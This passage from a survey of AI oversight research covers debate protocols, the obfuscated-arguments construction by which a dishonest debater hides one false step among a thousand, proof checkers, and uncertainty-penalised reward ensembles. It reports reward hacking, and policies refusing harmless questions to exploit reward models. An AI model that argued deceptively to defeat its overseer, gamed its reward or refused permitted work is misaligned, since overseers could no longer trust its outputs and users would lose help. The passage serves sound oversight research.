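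Answers in strategy and philosophy seem even harder to check. A company learns how its plan turned out only years later, and it never learns how the rejected plans would have done. Philosophers can't settle most of their disputes by experiment, and experts who have carefully read the same arguments still disagree. Correct answers in these fields may still be checkable, but an overseer who accepted only those that a quick check could confirm would accept very few.

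### Questioning a stronger party

Interactive proofs, the idea behind prover-verifier games, can let an overseer check more by asking questions than by reading a finished argument. Suppose an overseer can't tell red from green, and a prover says that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The overseer hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly, but otherwise the prover has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the overseer that the colours differ, even though the overseer can't see the difference.

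*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two competing AI systems take turns making short statements, and that a human overseer then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Suppose one debater claims that a million-step calculation gives a certain result. The debater must also state the intermediate result at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. After 20 such rounds, a single step remains, which the overseer can check by hand.

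In theory, debate greatly extends what a weak overseer can judge. Irving and colleagues showed that an overseer limited to quick checks can judge debates on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include whether a player can force a win in certain board games, whatever replies the other player makes. Some questions of strategy have the same form. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knows which half of the argument to dispute.

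### One false step among a thousand

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people on physics questions, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their example from formal logic shows how to construct such an argument. Suppose a debater must defend a false claim F. The debater picks another statement, A, that both sides think is equally likely to be true or false, and argues:

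1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Steps 1 and 2 together imply F, which is false, so at least one of them must be wrong. Step 1 is wrong if A is false, and step 2 is wrong if A is true, because it then leads from a truth to a falsehood. The opponent can't say which step is wrong without knowing whether A is true, and neither side knows that.

The debater can defend each step in the same way. To defend a step P, the debater picks another uncertain statement B and argues two new steps, "if B, then P" and "if the first new step is true, then P is true". Both new steps are true if P is true, but if P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Each round doubles the number of steps, so after ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps and exactly one is false.

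An opponent who has to dispute one step will pick a correct one 1,023 times out of 1,024. The overseer then sees a long argument whose only checked step was correct. An honest debater's correct argument of the same length would look the same to the overseer, so training on the overseer's verdicts would reward both debaters almost equally.

An honest debater might be able to discredit a dishonest argument without finding its flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into parts, and denies that any part contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but finding the false denial would require factoring it, which may be infeasible. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would work in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to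 find a factor proves little. They found no similar way to expose the dishonest arguments in the physics debates.

The honest physics arguments were also long. Two of them already had about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written out. The overseer often had to be at least 99% sure of a final step to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 60 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 55%.

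Debaters could instead write out their whole arguments and have every step checked, but this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters' computing power is limited, an overseer can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. That loses most of what debate was expected to add. The length of an argument also depends on who checks it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be quite short in a form that an AI can judge but far too long to produce in a form that a person can judge.

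Many correct answers probably fall outside these limits. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can prove it, in a reasonable time, to a layperson who checks every step. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an approach will get messy but be unable to say why. A model trained on far more examples could reach many correct conclusions without being able to explain them. If developers rewarded it only for conclusions with checkable arguments, training would not encourage it to report the others.

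### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The debate then proceeds as follows:

1. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and which combinations are likely.
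2. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
3. The prover splits that subclaim further, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new pieces.
4. If the new probabilities imply a different figure for the subclaim, the prover gains or loses in proportion to the difference, depending on whether the prover predicted its direction.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new figures.

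The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator's own opinion agrees with the prover's answer.

In the example with 1,024 steps, the estimator knows that F is false but not where the argument fails. It can assign each step a probability of 1,023/1,024 of being true, on the basis that exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be the one. If the prover challenges this probability as too low for some step, its average gain is exactly zero, because it gains about 0.001 when the step is true but loses about 0.999 in the one debate in 1,024 when the step is false.

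The difficulty comes when F is true and the prover knows that all 1,024 steps are correct, but the estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The estimator is completely wrong about F, yet its error on each final step is only 0.001, so an honest prover gains almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable. A way of splitting a claim is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. If 600 of 900 studies are favourable, 150 of those would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together, so $\rho$ is 4. By contrast,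 a proof with 600 essential steps can fail every time even though each step is 99% reliable, because six steps at random could always be wrong.

The main theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting, provided the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly. In the logic example $\rho$ is 2 and $d$ is 10, so the guarantee is less than 0.0005. Developers would need to run about a thousand debates to get a useful training signal, which is no better than disputing steps at random. The protocol helps only when $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each level.

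A dishonest prover gains little on average even if the argument is unstable, so without stability the protocol still resists false arguments but may reject true ones. The stability condition selects for checkable arguments. One stable argument is enough, so a prover that can't rely on a delicate proof that a program works might offer many overlapping tests instead. In that case selection changes only the argument, but if no stable argument is available, the correct answer loses.

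The theorem also leaves practical problems. The bound on the estimator's computation grows eightfold with each additional subclaim per level, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its method for constructing one requires the true answers in advance. Earlier experiments with ordinary debates between language models showed some positive signs but did not test this protocol.

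Mathematical proofs are usually as unstable as arguments can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use debate only for less exact subclaims. Their own work shows why computer-checked proofs are appealing. A mistake in the definition of stability made the main theorem of an earlier preprint wrong, and three of the co-authors later found and fixed it.

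### Proofs that nobody has read

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether or not a person could understand the argument. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean and verify it. As in Kim and Lee's system, the checkable version came after the answer.

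The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is a more extreme case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that by 21 November an independently written checker had gone through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

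A mistake in any of those results could have invalidated the whole proof, so the proof would do badly in a prover-estimator debate. But the checker examined all of them, so nobody had to guess where a flaw might be. Although nobody can read the proof, it is legible because an overseer can use a proof checker to tell that it is right.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discusses a short formula, found with the AI model Fable, that disproves a well-known conjecture in algebra. Understanding the result takes separate work. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials never sends two nearby points to the same place, in a sense that algebra makes precise, it never sends any two points to the same place. The formula satisfies the condition on nearby points everywhere, but sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2,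 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

A brief calculation confirms that the counterexample is correct, but it leaves the formula looking like what Tao calls a "massive miracle". One would expect the condition to impose about 1,299 equations on the coefficients, but a formula of this size has far fewer coefficients than that. Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. A small change to the inputs doesn't swap one factor for another, so nearby inputs give different outputs. The last part of the construction works only for a particular choice of three-dimensional slice, and Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

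A proof checker can't measure how much a mathematician would learn from a proof, so selecting proofs because they pass one doesn't reward a policy for explaining them well. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher's response to another of OpenAI's results, complains that the written proof dwells on routine setup and buries the important idea, and adds that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding".

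People must also judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, it proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Software tested the last three. For the first, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had carefully examined the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. If that statement had been wrong, the proof would have been valid but would have proved something else.

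Even a correct statement may not be the one people care about most. OpenAI's proof settles a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that the official prize rules accept, in which an outside force is allowed. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved a breakdown without any force in November. A proof checker would accept both proofs but could not determine which answers the more interesting question.

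A mathematical statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking the statement by hand takes much less work than checking the proof. Writing a complete formal description of what a program should do can take as much work as writing the program. Nobody knows how to write such a description for a business strategy or a philosophical argument.

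## What do penalties for uncertain scores do to the answers chosen?

Most tasks people give language models have no proof checker, so the policy's reward is an estimate by a person or a reward model. Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. If developers can tell which ones are unreliable, they can use a pessimistic reward, which lowers those estimates. The policy then gets high reward only for outputs that the reward model can score fairly reliably.

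An ordinary reward model gives a score but no estimate of how reliable that score is. The usual remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained slightly differently. The spread of their scores for an output serves as a measure of uncertainty.

### Combining five scores

Suppose a user asks how a small museum could attract more visitors. A bland answer suggests discounts and social media, while an unusual one suggests letting residents fill a room with objects from their own homes. Five reward models score them as follows.

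| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Unusual | 0.0, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning such scores into a single reward:

- *Mean:* take the average score.
- *Worst case:* take the lowest score.
- *Uncertainty-weighted:* take the average and subtract $\lambda$ times the variance, where the developer chooses $\lambda$.

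The unusual answer has the higher mean score (1.5 to 1.0), but the bland one has the higher worst-case score (0.7 to 0). The uncertainty-weighted rule selects the unusual answer when $\lambda$ is below about 0.52.

The mean gives limited protection, because one model that scores an answer far too high can raise its average enough for it to be chosen. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, so an answer's reward is too high only if all five models overrate it. But one model that scores a good answer too low can keep it from being chosen, and a larger ensemble is more likely to contain such a model.

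The worst-case rule also needs scores on a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Each model can therefore add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, and the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant. They solved this with a small training penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

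### Where the variance penalty comes from

Hahami and colleagues derive the uncertainty-weighted rule from an imagined contest. Let $p$ describe the rewards that an output might deserve, given what the reward models have learned. An opponent can replace $p$ with a gloomier distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest value that the opponent can reach:

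$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ E_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}$$

To find it, let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Writing out the definitions shows that, for every $Q$,

$$E_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The opponent therefore does best by choosing $Q^*$, which leaves

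$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this becomes

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The other two rules are its extremes. As $\beta$ grows, the opponent can no longer afford to change anything, and the general formula approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, changes become free, the opponent puts all the weight on the worst possibility, and the formula approaches the lowest score.

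With normal uncertainty, the museum answers get these pessimistic rewards:

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Reward at β = 0.5 | Reward at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Unusual | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

The preference switches at $\beta = 0.96$. Nothing about the answers changes at that point, only the developer's caution.

If the means and standard deviations correctly describe what the overseer should believe, and the two uncertainties are independent, the unusual answer is better 69% of the time and by half a point on average. Choosing the bland answer at $\beta = 0.5$ therefore loses half a point of expected quality. Smith and Winkler's correction ranks options by expected quality, so it would choose the unusual answer.

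Hahami and colleagues also derive a version of the formula with the sign reversed, $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which *raises* the reward of uncertain outputs. It treats the chance that an output is ideal as proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ and averages over the possible rewards, so high rewards count for more than low ones. At $\beta = 0.5$, the unusual answer scores 2.5 and the bland one 1.04. The mathematics alone therefore does not favour caution. The argument for caution is that the policy will search for outputs that the reward models overrate, so developers shouldn't take the mean rewards at face value.

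The formula also depends on a good estimate of the variance. With five reward models, Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in that estimate at 71% of the true value. If the unusual answer's true variance is 1, its penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ could easily come out as 0.3 or 1.7, and at 0.3 the unusual answer would win. Best-of-n makes this worse because, among many unusual answers, it tends to pick one on which the five models agree by luck.

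The five scores also aren't normally distributed. At $\beta = 0.1$, the short formula gives the unusual answer a score of −3.5, although no model scored it below 0. The general formula gives it about 0.16. Hahami and colleagues warn that the short formula penalizes too heavily when $\beta$ is small and the models split into two camps, for example if eight out of ten like an answer and two object.

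### The guarantee

Offline reinforcement learning, where a policy must learn from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions, has long used penalties for uncertainty. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove a guarantee that is easiest to understand when the policy makes a single choice.

Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of output $y$ and $r(y)$ its score. Suppose the developer knows a number $\Gamma(y)$ for each output such that the score is off by at most that much. The pessimistic policy chooses the output $\hat y$ with the highest value of $r(y) - \Gamma(y)$. If $y^*$ is the truly best output, then

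$$q(\hat y) \;\ge\; r(\hat y) - \Gamma(\hat y) \;\ge\; r(y^*) - \Gamma(y^*) \;\ge\; q(y^*) - 2\Gamma(y^*)$$

The outer steps hold because no score is off by more than $\Gamma$, and the middle step holds because $\hat y$ has the highest pessimistic score. The policy therefore loses at most $2\Gamma(y^*)$. For a task with many steps, the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the $\Gamma$ values along the best policy's path.

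Only the uncertainty about the *best* output appears in this bound. Suppose a good answer has a true quality of 1 and a $\Gamma$ of 0.1, and a hundred worthless answers have a true quality of 0 and a $\Gamma$ of 3. An overseer who picks the highest score may choose a worthless answer that happened to score 2.8. After the penalty, no worthless answer can score above 0, while the good answer scores at least 0.8, so the overseer picks the good answer however many outputs the judge misreads.

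The same bound is weak when the best answer is the uncertain one. Suppose the best answer has a true quality of 3 and a $\Gamma$ of 3, and its only rival has a true quality of 1 and a $\Gamma$ of 0.1. Even if both scores are exactly right, the penalty lowers the best answer's score to 0 and the rival's to 0.9, so the policy picks the rival and loses 2 points of true quality, where the bound allows a loss of up to 6.

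A better penalty would not remove this limit. For a standard class of problems, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much better results from the same data. They explain that the dataset may lack information about what the best policy would do. Developers would have to collect more data, for instance by sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge.

The guarantee also requires $\Gamma$ to bound the error for every output at once, and an ensemble's disagreement is only a proxy for such a bound.

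### Errors that only some models make

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in RLHF, with encouraging results. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They then trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each on identical data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data.

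With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 samples, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% in final gold score with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

Reinforcement learning optimised more strongly, and the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to achieve the same, and the resulting policy was notably worse. An ensemble thus let the policy move further from the starting model and benefit from doing so.

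These numbers also cast doubt on the formula of Hahami and colleagues, which uses one $\beta$ for both the KL penalty and the variance penalty. They share the value for simplicity and accept that developers could set the two separately. A KL coefficient of 0.01 would imply $\lambda = 50$, a hundred times the value of 0.5 that worked best in Coste's best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues did not train a policy with their formula, so there is no evidence yet that the shared value is a good default.

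The random label noise in Coste's design suited ensembles. But real raters share tastes that every reward model trained on their judgements can learn.

### Errors that every model makes

Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, tested ensembles on comparisons labelled by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate, but they diverged once a policy began to optimise against them. When two reward models with different pretraining ranked the same 16 outputs, they put different outputs first more than half the time.

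Researchers used a single reward model and two kinds of ensemble to choose the best of up to 64 summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with the starting policy's. Summaries chosen by the single model won 85.3% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining. This suggests building ensembles from models with different pretraining. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. Taking the mean usually did as well as any other rule, and the worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, was generally inferior.

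Even the more varied ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake:

- A policy trained to be helpful put about half its answers in the form of a list. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons had that form.
- A policy trained for good summaries doubled their length and copied more from the original post.
- A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

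The summaries in the last case became easier to defend and less informative. The ensemble in these runs averaged its members' scores without penalising uncertainty, so a penalty did not cause this change. A penalty would probably not have prevented it either, because the individual members showed the same trends and there was little disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models often extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from their training data.

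Shared training data can have the same effect. In the programming example, five reward models that copied the reviewer perfectly would all rank the faulty program C first, and their disagreement would be zero.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on the problem. Suppose each of $J$ reward models makes an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is an error they all share and $u_j$ is the model's own. If these parts are independent,

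$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement between models does not reflect the error they share. Take two ensembles of five models, where every model's error has a variance of 1. In the first, the errors are independent, so the expected disagreement is 0.8 and the average prediction has an error variance of 0.2. In the second, the models share 90% of the error variance, so the expected disagreement is only 0.08, but the average prediction has an error variance of 0.92. The second ensemble has a tenth of the disagreement but is much less accurate, and adding more models can never bring its error variance below 0.9.

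No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. If all five models overrate lists by one point, they give the same scores as they would if lists really were one point better. To detect the error, developers need an outside standard, such as tests that run a program. If that standard is noisy, its noise looks just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two standards with independent errors can separate the noise from the shared error, and they recommend standards of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

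They also bound the quality lost by choosing the candidate with the highest average score. If errors are light-tailed with variance $v$, the expected loss compared with the best of $K$ candidates is at most

$$2\sqrt{2v \log K}$$

The bound is 73% higher for 64 candidates than for four. Switching from the ensemble with mostly shared errors to the one with separate errors would cut it by more than half. The bound is only an upper limit on the damage, so the actual damage may be smaller.

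Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about adding models. As an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean approaches the performance of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models that the process could have produced. The gap between the two shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of models, so halving it may take four times as many models. Adding models brings the policy closer to the ideal one if that average matches true quality, but closer to a biased result if the average is biased.

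A variance penalty removes reward for outputs that only some reward models overrate, but leaves it for outputs that all of them overrate. Under strong optimisation, the remaining errors should increasingly be ones that all the models share. The chosen outputs will then seem easy to judge because the models agree about them, even when they are all wrong. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual error.

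### Too little caution and too much

Later methods try to detect uncertainty without an ensemble. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train the reward model itself to score cautiously. They use an ordinary reward model to select the best of 64 outputs, then train it to give the selected outputs lower scores relative to reference answers while still predicting the human comparisons. Training can therefore lower an output's score freely only where doing so doesn't conflict with the human data.

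Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism makes training exclude good policies. Their warning is mainly about KL penalties, which discourage every large departure from the starting model, including good ones. Their experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, again on Reddit summaries, supports the warning. The table gives the percentage of summaries that a larger language model preferred to human-written ones.

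| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 40.8 |

The policy collapsed when trained with neither a pessimistic reward nor a KL penalty. Either one alone prevented the collapse, but using both gave a win rate almost 5 points lower than using one. The policy with only the pessimistic reward moved about 12 times as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, as the policy with only the KL penalty. Their win rates were 40.8% and 40.2%, a gap too small to mean much. The pessimistic reward helped more in best-of-64 selection, where it raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

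A second test gives better evidence, because true quality was known exactly. The policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the model that defined "positive" also scored the results. The pessimistic reward reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the human data cover. Like the guarantee of Jin and colleagues, theirs is not useful for good policies that the data do not cover.

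Staying close to the starting model is not reliably safe either. *Pessimism's Paradox* attributes the failures of conservative training to outputs that differ from those in the reward models' training data.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unusual answers. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unlike those the network was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score. This reverses an exploration method in reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching states it can't yet predict.

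The researchers sampled 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter model and chose one by the reward model's score, by the penalised score, or by typicality alone. They trained the predictor only on grade-school problems from GSM8K. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Reward model | Penalised score | Typicality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
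| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Selecting answers by typicality alone beat selecting them by the reward model's score alone on all three tests, so favoring familiar answers can raise true quality. For this, typical answers only have to be better than the odd ones that an unreliable reward model scores highly. This reward model was very unreliable on the reasoning tasks, where its accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% as the number of samples grew. On GSM8K, where its scores were more informative, combining them with typicality did slightly better than typicality alone.

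Yu and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, consider it too conservative to keep the whole distribution of outputs close to the starting model's, because this treats every unusual answer as equally suspect. The penalty Yu and colleagues use depends on the reward model's features. When they replaced those features with the output of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method. But all three tests have one correct answer per question, so they can't show how the penalty would affect a story, a research idea or the museum proposal, where being unusual may be part of being good.

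A penalty can also make a policy *less* evasive. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a single reward model to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each output's reward. They call an output uncertain if its range of likely rewards overlaps heavily with those of other outputs, and they subtract ten times this overlap from its reward. They then use a smaller model to judge the trained policies' answers against GPT-4o's.

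At their peaks, the penalised policy won 54.7% of comparisons and one trained on an ordinary reward model won 49.1%. Ensembles delayed the decline in quality from step 640 to step 896 but hardly improved the peak, which was 47.0% for the mean, 50.3% for the worst case and 47.8% for the uncertainty-weighted rule. One reason may be that the ensembles were poor at detecting unfamiliar material. Their uncertainty was about the same for ordinary chat as for legal questions or Japanese text, whereas the new reward model's was clearly higher for the unfamiliar material.

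Sun and colleagues print two examples in which the policy without a penalty refused harmless questions and the penalised one answered them. Refusing had presumably become a way to exploit the ordinary reward model. The penalty therefore favours bland answers only if the reward model is more certain about them, and a reward model can also be unsure about a needless refusal. Two examples can't show how often this happens. When the researchers raised the penalty's multiplier from 10 to 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

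### When people really do disagree

So far, uncertainty has meant that a reward model lacks information. Scores can also vary because raters want different things, and more data will not remove that variation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is or what instructions they followed.

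Their method learns a distribution of values for each output. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability that a rater prefers output $a$ to output $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters split evenly over an output that they would otherwise be expected to like or dislike, the model can explain this with a large variance. Another version, called categorical, spreads probability over a fixed set of values and can represent two opposing camps.

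They tried this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data didn't include which goal each rater had used. They then tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, by having it score a safe reply and a harmful reply to each prompt. The risk-averse version scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its score distribution, so a reply scored low if some raters would strongly object to it.

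| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply (%) | Agrees with raters on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary, both kinds of data | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Compared with using the same model's mean score, risk aversion more than halved the preference for harmful replies without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. It worked because disagreement between the two groups of raters was a good sign of danger. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured only which reply the reward model preferred and did not train a policy on the risk-averse score. The result therefore doesn't show whether strong optimisation would find harmful replies that neither group had condemned, or push the policy towards replies nobody could object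 to.

In one of their simulations, the same caution leads to a choice with a lower average value. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are easy to judge and worth exactly $a$. Options from 0.8 up are worth either $2a$ or nothing, with equal chances, so they are also worth $a$ on average. The option with the highest average value is therefore 1. A risk-averse overseer avoids options from 0.8 up because they might be worth nothing, and chooses one just below 0.8, with an average value about a fifth below the maximum.

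Whether that is a mistake depends on why the values vary. The overseer may be right to prefer an option that serves everyone if half of all users get nothing from the contested one. But if the values vary only because of noise in how people judge the contested option, that preference lowers quality without protecting any user. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so the reward model can't distinguish them.

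Penalizing uncertain scores doesn't automatically protect people who differ from the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot that learns from mostly wealthy students not to mention a grant for poorer ones. Suppose that, compared with leaving the grant out, mentioning it raises the score by 10 points for the poorest fifth of students and lowers everyone else's score by 1. Mentioning it is better by 1.2 points on average. But a rule that compares only the worst outcomes would leave it out, because the worst outcome is −1 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 0 if it doesn't. If the developer instead counted missing the grant as a loss of 10 points for the poorer students, the same rule would mention it.

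## When does caution produce bland or evasive answers?

A penalty for uncertainty favours the bland museum plan when reward models agree more about it. But language models also give bland answers when nobody has added such a penalty, so other causes must be at work. "Bland" can mean at least four things, and researchers measure them separately:

- *Low diversity.* The model gives much the same answer every time. Researchers sample many answers to one prompt, turn each into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings) and measure how far apart the embeddings are.
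- *Typical wording.* The text is easy to predict. The usual measure is the average surprise per token, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a language model gave to the token that came next.
- *Little information.* The summaries that became shorter and lost their numbers under factuality training are an example.
- *Evasion.* The model refuses, or replies with a stock phrase.

A model's stories can become more varied in vocabulary while becoming more similar in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, with stories from a fully trained version. An index of varied vocabulary was higher for the trained model (0.80, compared with 0.23 for the base model), but the average distance in meaning between its stories was smaller (0.20, compared with 0.54).

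Diversity scores also need a baseline. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. However, neither study collected human answers for comparison. Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

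### Raters who reward refusals

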